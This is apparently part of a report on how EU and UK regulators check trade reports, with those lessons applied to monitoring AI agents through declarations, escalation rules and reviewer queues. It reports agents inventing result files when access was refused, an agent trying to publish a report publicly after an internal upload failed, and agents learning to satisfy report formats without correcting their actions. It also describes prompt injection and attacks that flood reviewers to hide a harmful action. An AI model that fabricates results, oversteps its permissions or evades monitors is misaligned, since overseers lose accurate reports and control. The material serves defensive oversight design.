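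| What the indicator flags | Mid-2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The parties report different numbers of open trades | About 30% | 10% to 12% |
| The parties report different numbers of open positions, which combine several trades | About 55% | 10% to 12% |
| One party's report has no partner from the other | About 30% | 10% to 12% |

Even after a year and a half of corrections, each indicator still flagged about one record in nine. The figures are worse for securities financing, in which firms lend cash or securities against collateral. In late 2025, the two parties' collateral reports did not match in about 65 percent of cases. ESMA attributes this to the nature of the business, because the two sides update their collateral records differently. When mismatches are this common, a single one is almost no evidence of whether a firm is honest.

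ESMA's checks on MiFIR transactions show that mismatched reports can have trivial causes. Some firms' systems strip the leading zeros from a trade's identification code, so one side reports "00417" and the other "417", and software can't match them. The two sides' timestamps are allowed to differ by at most one second. ESMA attributes gaps of under seven seconds to network delays, and gaps of around an hour to badly synchronized clocks. Differences in the reported quantity came mostly from two countries, which suggests a local reporting practice.

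A mismatch also doesn't show which party made the mistake. So if banks A and B are in different countries, the authority in each country may have to contact the bank there about the same contract.

Keeping two accounts of every trade is expensive. ESMA (2026) lists two-sided reporting and reconciling the reports among the main sources of cost, along with frequent rule changes and overlapping laws. It proposes a single framework in which firms would report data once for several purposes, and estimates net savings of €250 million to €1 billion a year. That estimate covers the whole reform, so it doesn't show how much matching alone costs. In its *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026), ESMA also insists that authorities keep the data they use. According to Linklaters' *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings*, the new system could be in place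 by the second half of 2031.

### Following up with the worst reporters

Other indicators track implausible or missing content in reports that have already passed the format check. The share of records for contracts with no end date, or one more than 51 years away, fell from about 11 percent in mid-2024 to 2 percent at the end of 2025. The share for contracts with no current value rose above 25 percent in the spring of 2025 before falling to around 10 percent.

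ESMA and the national authorities have agreed to act when an indicator exceeds a threshold, generally 5 percent. At the end of 2024, they also followed up on an indicator of only 1.36 percent. It concerns the field that names who is responsible for the report. When that field is wrong, it is hard to trace any other error to the right firm.

For that round of checks, ESMA asked 18 national authorities to contact 86 entities about 228 reporting issues. These numbers exclude the false positives the authorities identified. A year later, 149 of the issues (65 percent) had improved significantly, which ESMA defines as a drop of at least half in the number of misreported contracts.

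ESMA attributes most of the improvement to the follow-up, but there was no comparison group. At the end of 2024, 20.5 percent of records across the whole market had conflicting numbers of trades, and 22.2 percent had conflicting numbers of positions. A year later, both shares were between 10 and 12 percent, a drop of roughly 40 to 55 percent. Many of the 86 entities might therefore have nearly halved their errors without a call from the regulator. But the worst reporters may account for a large part of the market's errors, in which case contacting them could have caused much of the general improvement.

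Very few cases end in a sanction. In 2024, national authorities issued two measures or sanctions for derivatives reporting, one in Finland and one in Germany, with fines totalling €90,000. They issued none for securities financing reports or for the MiFIR transaction reports that they use to detect market abuse. In 2023, they issued seven for derivatives reporting, with fines of €342,705. A&O Shearman's *ESMA publishes second consolidated report on sanctions for 2024* (2025) reports more than 970 sanctions and measures across all the areas ESMA covers, with fines of over €100 million. Enforcement takes time, so faults from the new derivatives format may still lead to sanctions in later years.

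### When bad reporting is an offense

The UK kept its own version of MiFIR after leaving the EU, and its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), issued its first two fines under that law in 2025. The first was for Infinox, which sells contracts for difference. These let a client bet on the price of a share without owning it, and the FCA considers them especially vulnerable to market abuse. The second was for the broker Sigma. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) to Infinox and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) to Sigma set out how it calculated each fine:

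| | Infinox | Sigma |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reports | 46,053 missing | 924,584 incomplete or inaccurate |
| Period | Six months | Five years |
| Starting figure, at £2 per report | £92,106 | £1,849,168 |
| Seriousness | 20% of that: £18,421 | 30% of that: £554,750 |
| Aggravating factors | Plus 10%: £20,263 | Plus 40%: £776,650 |
| Deterrence | Times 7: £141,843 | Times 2: £1,553,300 |
| Discount for settling | Minus 30%: £99,200 | Minus 30%: £1,087,300 |

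The FCA found that neither firm had acted deliberately or recklessly, and it identified no profit from the breaches. Infinox started a new line of business in October 2022 and relied on one person to work out which trades it had to report. Nobody checked that person's work, and the firm reported nothing from an account that handled about 60 percent of the new trades. Sigma had set up its reporting system incorrectly, so its reports swapped buyers and sellers, among other errors. A format check could easily miss a swap because every field can still hold a valid value. Sigma's errors had gone on for more than four years when the FCA raised them in May 2023.

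Weak controls and the scale of the failures made both cases more serious. Sigma's faults affected close to 100 percent of its reportable transactions, and the FCA had already fined it for similar failures in October 2022. Both firms were slow to tell the regulator. An outside reviewer told Infinox about the missing reports on 16 March 2023, but the firm did not confirm the problem until 31 May, after the FCA had noticed a discrepancy itself and asked about it. Infinox first estimated that about 6,000 reports were missing, and took a year to produce the correct number.

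The harm the FCA describes is mostly that regulators see less of what happens in the market. If a firm leaves out trades or reverses the buyer and seller, regulators may overlook insider dealing by one of its clients or take longer to investigate it. The FCA therefore didn't need evidence of insider dealing to treat the reporting failures as serious.

Sigma's earlier case did involve missed checks for market abuse. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2022) covers a trading desk that Sigma opened in December 2014 to sell contracts for difference and similar bets. In January 2016, the FCA noticed anomalies in Sigma's transaction reports. It then learned that the firm had reported none of the desk's client trades and had never reported a suspicious trade. The FCA counted about 56,000 unreported or misreported transactions and 97 suspicious trades or orders that Sigma should have identified. Sigma's board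 kept no minutes, and the director in charge of compliance had no training in transaction reporting. The FCA fined the firm £531,600 and three of its directors more than £200,000 in total, and it banned two of those directors.

Faulty reports were a useful lead here, but they led to a badly run firm, Sigma, which had failed to spot 97 suspicious trades by its clients. This is also a single case, which became public because the FCA found something. Neither ESMA nor the FCA compares the reports of firms involved in market abuse with those of other firms, so these sources don't provide a likelihood ratio for a faulty trade report.

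### What could be reproduced for agents

The closest equivalent to bank B is the system that the agent acts on. In the storage example, the storage service can log each folder it deletes. If the agent reports deleting "/archive/logs/2024" and the service logs "/archive/logs/2025", the overseer has two conflicting accounts. The log only counts as a second account if the agent can't edit it.

The overseer would have some advantages over ESMA. Two banks' reports have equal standing, but a storage service directly records what it did, so if its log conflicts with the agent's report, the agent's report is more likely to be wrong. The harness could also give every tool call an ID that appears in both accounts, which would prevent many failed matches. The overseer would still need rules for ignoring harmless differences, because treating "/archive/logs/2024" and "/archive/logs/2024/" as different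 folders would repeat the problem with the leading zeros.

Without such rules, if 10 percent of a million agent actions produced a mismatch, as in the better European figures, the overseer would have 100,000 flags to review. European regulators handle that rate in the only practical way, by counting the share of flagged records and contacting the worst reporters.

A match still wouldn't show that the action was acceptable, just as two traders who agree to manipulate a price can file identical, accurate reports of the trade.

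**Reports after the event.** An agent could also report what it has done, such as how many files it deleted and from where, and the harness could compare this with the drive. In finance, late corrections are still useful because investigators can study old trades. Sigma, for example, finished correcting and resubmitting five years of reports in February 2025. But a report made after a permanent deletion comes too late to replace a declaration made beforehand. The agent's session may have ended by the time someone finds an error in the report, and the company would then have to reconstruct the report from the harness's log.

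The FCA fined Infinox as a firm, although the failure began with one employee's unchecked work. EMIR similarly leaves a firm responsible when someone else files its reports. The equivalent for agents would be to hold the company that runs them responsible for the quality of their reports. An agent can't pay a fine, and penalties in training can backfire, as Google's accidental one did. Holding the company responsible makes sense when the fault is in the setup. If a harness swapped two fields in every declaration, as Sigma's system swapped buyers and sellers, replacing the model would not fix the error.

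A company could also repeat Infinox's mistake by giving its agent a new tool and forgetting to require declarations for it. The missing declarations would not raise the rejection rate, because they would never be submitted for checking. To find them, the company would have to compare the number of actions in the tool's log with the number of declarations.

**Quality indicators** are the easiest part to copy, since a harness can calculate the share of failed reports for each model, tool and type of fault. A company could set a threshold, investigate the worst cases and measure again after a fix. To see whether the fix had worked, it could also leave some comparable agents unchanged for a while, which ESMA did not do. ESMA had to wait a year for its results, but an agent that takes thousands of actions a day could provide enough data within days.

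## What should happen when a report fails a check?

A company can send every failed report to a person, have software repair them all, or respond according to the kind of failure, how often it recurs and what is at stake. Under all three policies, the company first holds the action.

### Three policies

The argument for escalating every failure is that an action nobody can check shouldn't go ahead unseen. A person may notice a problem that no rule covers, and the company doesn't have to guess in advance which failures are harmless. The main objection is the volume of reports that people would have to review. Most failed reports are harmless, and people who review a long run of harmless requests can miss most of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did, so escalating everything may add a lot of work for very little protection.

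Under a repair policy, software returns each failed report to the agent with an error message, and the company looks for misconduct only in what its agents do. This fits the evidence that most faults come from schemas, hosts and checkers. Airlines similarly refile flight plans, and banks correct trade reports. But repair can erase evidence. Suppose an agent declares a read, submits a delete command and then changes the declaration to "delete" after an error message. If the company keeps only the final version, it won't see the contradiction.

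A graded policy repairs common faults that are easy to fix and saves people's time for the rest. But someone has to set the limits, and an agent could learn to stay just inside them. Limits can also loosen over time. *RATION* (2026) describes a system that blocks any call that breaks an explicit rule. If a call only exceeds a limit on normal behavior, the system holds it, asks the agent to reconsider and then multiplies the limit by 1.5 to avoid constant interruptions. A limit that began at 20 calls would reach about 152 after five interruptions.

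The graded policy is still the most sensible of the three, because the harm from a mistake varies far more between actions than between kinds of failed report.

### When a review is worth its cost

An overseer should escalate an action when:

probability of harm × loss prevented > cost of review

The loss prevented is the size of the loss times the chance that the reviewer stops it. Harm includes damage from honest mistakes as well as from misconduct.

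Suppose an agent submits the same malformed report with two actions, a routine file read and an irreversible payment. In this invented example, one action in 10,000 is normally harmful, and a malformed report triples that risk to three in 10,000. A review costs $1 of someone's time and stops 80 percent of harmful actions.

| | File read | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the action is harmful | $10 | $20,000 |
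| Loss prevented by a review | $8 | $16,000 |
| Multiplied by the probability of harm | $0.0024 | $4.80 |
| Cost of review | $1 | $1 |
| Decision | Leave it to software | Send it to a person |

The payment would deserve a review even with a perfect report, since 0.0001 × $16,000 is $1.60. On these numbers, review is worthwhile for payments above $12,500 if the report is clean and above about $4,170 if it is malformed. The size of the payment matters more than the malformed report. If malformed reports were equally common in harmful and harmless actions, the two thresholds would be the same.

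The reviewer's quality can also reverse the decision. A reviewer who, like Anthropic's testers, stops only 13.6 percent of harmful actions would prevent an expected loss of $0.82 on the $20,000 payment, less than the review costs. The company would then need a better check, such as a reviewer with a shorter queue.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) expresses the same rule as a confidence threshold. An agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of review / cost of an error). If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75 percent. This formula assumes the reviewer is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) replaces the 1 with the reviewer's chance of being right, ignoring any cost of finishing the task. If the reviewer is right 90 percent of the time, the threshold in the same example falls to 65 percent.

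The harness should apply the escalation rule, because agents apply it inconsistently. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether to approve a loan, along with a prediction rule and its accuracy. GPT-5-mini escalated about half the time when the prediction rule was 53 percent accurate, while GPT-5-nano escalated that often when it was 91 percent accurate. Telling GPT-5-mini the relative costs and giving it more time to reason raised its share of correct choices from 64.7 to 87.1 percent. Newer models may do better, but a company would have to test them.

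The rule also treats each action separately, although one unreviewed error can spoil later work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this to the average cost per action:

cost = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here *a* is the share of actions that run without review, *c* is the cost of a review, *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed action and *β* is how strongly errors spread. If errors don't spread, the cheapest choice is to review everything when *h* is greater than *c* and nothing when *h* is smaller. If they do spread, some review can be worthwhile even when *h* is smaller. In the paper's illustrations, a company should review about a fifth of actions when the harm is about a third of the review cost, and 92 percent when the harm is 80 percent of the review cost. A company that assumed errors don't spread would review nothing in either case, which is probably too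 little when an agent's actions build on one another.

### A graded procedure

Here is how a graded response could work when the agent in the storage example declares its action as "tidy":

1. The harness does not execute the command, so nothing on the drive changes.
2. It returns a specific error that names the field, the rejected value and the four permitted words.
3. It allows a limited number of retries, perhaps three, and repeats every check each time.
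4. It logs every attempt, including the original declaration, the command and the error message.
5. It compares the number of failures with the usual rate for this model, tool and type of fault.
6. It sends the case to a person if the agent runs out of retries, if the report contradicts the command or the observed effects, or if the action is irreversible.
7. It isolates the one action. The agent can keep sorting other folders, but any work that depends on the deletion has to wait.

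If the deletion is permanent, a person reviews it even after the agent corrects "tidy" to "delete". If the company keeps snapshots of the drive, the corrected command can run without review. In either case, retrying first means any reviewer gets a readable report and its history.

A person reviews any contradiction, even if the agent later fixes it. If contradictions turn out to be common in harmless work, the company could limit reviews to contradictions that recur or involve serious actions.

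Several existing designs include parts of this procedure. Sato's draft limits repeated denials, Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user after repeated blocks, and Althoubi's gate blocks when an exact test fails but only warns when an uncertain one does. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) describes a system that repairs a single faulty call within a fixed budget instead of restarting the whole task.

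### What the error message should say

A retry helps most when the error gives the agent new information. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested this with 50 short text-adventure games. A model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and software ran it. If a command was impossible, such as opening a chest that was already open, the model got an error message and could try again, up to four attempts in total.

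| What the error message contained | Games solved by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games solved by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only that a command was not allowed | 14 | 8 |
| The location and the rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| The location, the rejected command and the allowed alternatives, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same information in labeled fields | 36 | 29 |

Most of the improvement came from listing the alternatives. Whether the message was in prose or labeled fields made little difference. Extra attempts without new information did not help. On a subset of 15 games, Qwen solved four with the bare message whether it had four, six or eight attempts. An error message for "tidy" should therefore list "read", "write", "move" and "delete".

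The best message also depends on the kind of error. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, distinguish temporary errors, where the agent should repeat the call, from errors it can fix by changing a value and errors it can't fix at all. In a small test, a data service refused a coding agent access, which the agent couldn't fix. Without guidance, Qwen3-8B invented a result file in two of six runs and Qwen3-32B in three of six. When the harness added guidance that retrying or changing the request wouldn't help and that the agent should tell the user, the models invented no files in 12 combined runs and reported the problem every time.

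The position of an error message can affect whether an agent stops calling a tool. In one arrangement, Woo and colleagues deleted the failed call from the conversation and attached the error message to the user's earlier request. Llama-3.1-8B then kept calling the tool after errors it couldn't fix. Adding "Do not call any tool again" had no effect, and the model stopped in none of 60 cases. When the message instead came in a new turn after the failed call, the model stopped in 59 of 60. An overseer reading the log of the first arrangement might have thought the agent was defying an instruction.

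Retrying a declaration is safe if the harness rejected it before the command ran, but retrying an action is riskier. Woo and colleagues warn that a payment may have gone through even if the confirmation never arrived, so a second attempt could pay twice. The harness should check the status of the first payment before allowing another.

The agent may also respond to an error by trying something worse. In one session at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. A harness that rechecked only the failed field could miss a change like this.

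### Learning only to satisfy the form

An agent can fix its report without fixing its action. In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) ran a controlled test of how a tool's description affects a model's mistakes. They gave a very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, eight software-diagnosis tasks and between three and 12 steps per run. The model saw the same rules for each tool as prose, as a formal schema, or as that schema with detailed error messages.

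| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema with detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that broke the rules | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that didn't help with the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks solved | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The schema prevented many malformed calls, but useless valid calls largely replaced them. The two kinds together came to about 6.3 calls per run with prose and 6.75 with a schema, out of about seven steps on average. The agent still solved nothing, but a company that tracked only malformed calls would have seen a 31 percent improvement.

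The detailed error messages made no measurable difference, which seems to conflict with Ray and Goyal's results. This model was most likely too weak to use them, since it is far smaller than the models in the text-adventure test and all 276 scored runs failed. The study is therefore poor evidence against detailed error messages, but it is a useful example of form improving when substance does not.

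Listing the permitted values creates a similar risk for declarations. An agent that learns it can't write "tidy" might write "read" beside a delete command, because "read" is on the list. The harness therefore has to compare the corrected declaration with the command again. If they conflict, the error should report the mismatch without supplying the matching word. Otherwise the agent could copy that word, and a match would show only that it had copied it.

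When an agent revises a report that labeled a delete command "read", the log can show whether it changed the label or the command. If the agent changed the label to "delete", it probably chose the wrong label at first. If it kept the label and switched to a command that only reads, the original command may have been the mistake. Neither change proves what the agent intended.

A stricter retry can require evidence that the agent can't supply by rewording its report. *Environment Steering* (2026) describes a system that sends the agent the rule it broke and the data sources it should take the new values from. In one example, the agent may disclose a social security number only for the patient in the request. It must build its answer from that patient's record, and software checks where the values came from before anything runs.

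### Counting repeated failures

The number of failures means little without the usual failure rate. Suppose a model normally gets 2 percent of its declarations wrong on a certain tool, or about two in every 100. If failures are independent, a batch of 100 declarations would have eight or more failures by chance about once in 1,000 batches. Eight failures are therefore a good reason to investigate, but a company that checks 1,000 combinations of model and tool every day would get about one such alarm a day even if nothing had changed.

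Retries, like repeated blocks in auto mode, are usually not independent. The company should measure how often harmless reports still fail after three retries instead of estimating that rate by multiplying 2 percent by itself.

Which failures the company counts together also matters. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a system that scores each request for risk and adds points for frequent activity. In one experiment, the system approved 11 requests from an agent to read public data. When the agent then asked to transfer money, the earlier reads raised the request's risk score from 50 to 70, and the system denied it instead of referring it to a person. Fernandez fixed this by counting activity separately for each combination of agent, action and resource. The system also had a cooldown that blocked an agent after three denials, even from unrelated work.

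With a separate count for each tool, an agent could spread its failures across many tools and stay below the limit on each. Fernandez keeps a count of denials for the whole agent for this reason. A company could do the same with failed reports, but respond to a high total with a review of the log rather than an automatic block.

### Fixed rules first, a slower check second

In *SIEVE*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a graded check against attackers who hide instructions in emails, documents and other material an agent reads. Before the agent starts, a model turns the user's request into a plan of expected tool calls and records where each value should come from. Fixed rules compare every call with the plan. For example, if the user asked to transfer $50, the amount must be 50. A call that fully matches the plan runs immediately. If a call departs from the plan, or the rules can't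 determine whether it matches, a second model examines it.

SIEVE then calculates a score:

score = 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × relevance + 0.1 × source reliability + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

Necessity is the second model's judgment of whether the user's task requires the action. Each tool has a fixed risk rating, such as 0.1 for reading a file and 1.0 for sending money. SIEVE approves the action if the score is at least 0.8, blocks it if the score is 0.5 or less, and otherwise asks the user. If the first three terms add up to 0.75, SIEVE approves a file read, which scores 0.84, but asks the user about a payment, which scores 0.75.

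On tasks without attacks, the slower check examined an average of 2.05 actions per task, 43 percent fewer than the 3.60 it examined when Liang and colleagues sent it everything. The agent completed 97.5 percent of the tasks either way. But the fixed rules still failed to clear more than half of the actions in these harmless tasks, so treating each failure as suspicious would have produced many false alarms.

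Attackers succeeded in 5.9 percent of 320 attempts against SIEVE, compared with 33.1 percent against an agent with no defense. Liang and colleagues read all 19 successful attacks. In each, the user had told the agent to follow instructions in a document or other outside source, and the attacker had replaced those instructions. Neither the rules nor the second model had an authentic copy for comparison. Asking the user might not have helped either, since the user may not have known what the original said.

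SIEVE checks payments less strictly than the graded procedure above requires. A payment that matches the plan skips the slower check, and the risk rating can change the score by at most 0.1. A company could keep SIEVE's fast route for reversible actions and have a person review large or irreversible ones.

### Who should receive the alarm

An engineer can fix a broken schema but may not be the right person to judge whether an agent is hiding something. The company should decide in advance who gets each alarm:

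| Alarm | Who gets it first | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed reports rise across many agents | Engineer | Look for a recent change to the schema, host or checker |
| One agent runs out of retries | Engineer | Test the error message and try another host, then pass the case to a safety reviewer if neither explains it |
| The target is vague because the request was | User | Clarify the request |
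| The action is irreversible | The person responsible for the affected system | Approve or refuse the action |
| The report contradicts the observed effects | Safety reviewer, with an engineer's help | Limit the damage, then look for causes such as junctions or triggers |
| Failures cluster around forbidden actions | Safety reviewer | Compare them with the agent's reports on similar permitted actions |

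*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that each flag name the person who decides and include the evidence, the options, what is on hold and what would let it resume. For the permanent deletion, the flag could show the command, both declarations and a list of the affected files, and note that only this deletion is on hold. Whoever decides also needs the power to act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, recommends that reviewers be able to stop an agent, revoke its access to tools and reverse its actions where possible.

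### When failed reports flood the queue

If every failed report goes to a person, an agent can use up that person's attention by submitting faulty reports. Someone who has hijacked the agent could do this deliberately to hide one harmful action. Turan also simulated a similar attack on the same tiring reviewer, whose capacity was 25 reviews. Under a policy that escalated 88 percent of harmless actions, surrounding the harmful action with 50 harmless ones gave it about a 40 percent chance of getting through. Under a policy that escalated 26 percent, the attack didn't work at all until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions, but with enough of them it worked against both policies.

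The exact numbers depend on the assumed fatigue curve, but the attack is plausible and malformed reports take little effort to produce. Automatic retries handle many of them. The harness can also combine repeated copies of the same fault into one case and put format faults and payments in separate queues. If an agent reaches its limit on failed reports, the harness should pause that type of action instead of adding cases to the queue. It should never approve an action because nobody has answered.

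Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. They also suggest slipping known bad actions into the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. The company could replace the invented 80 percent in the escalation rule with that catch rate, and measure it again at the end of a long shift.
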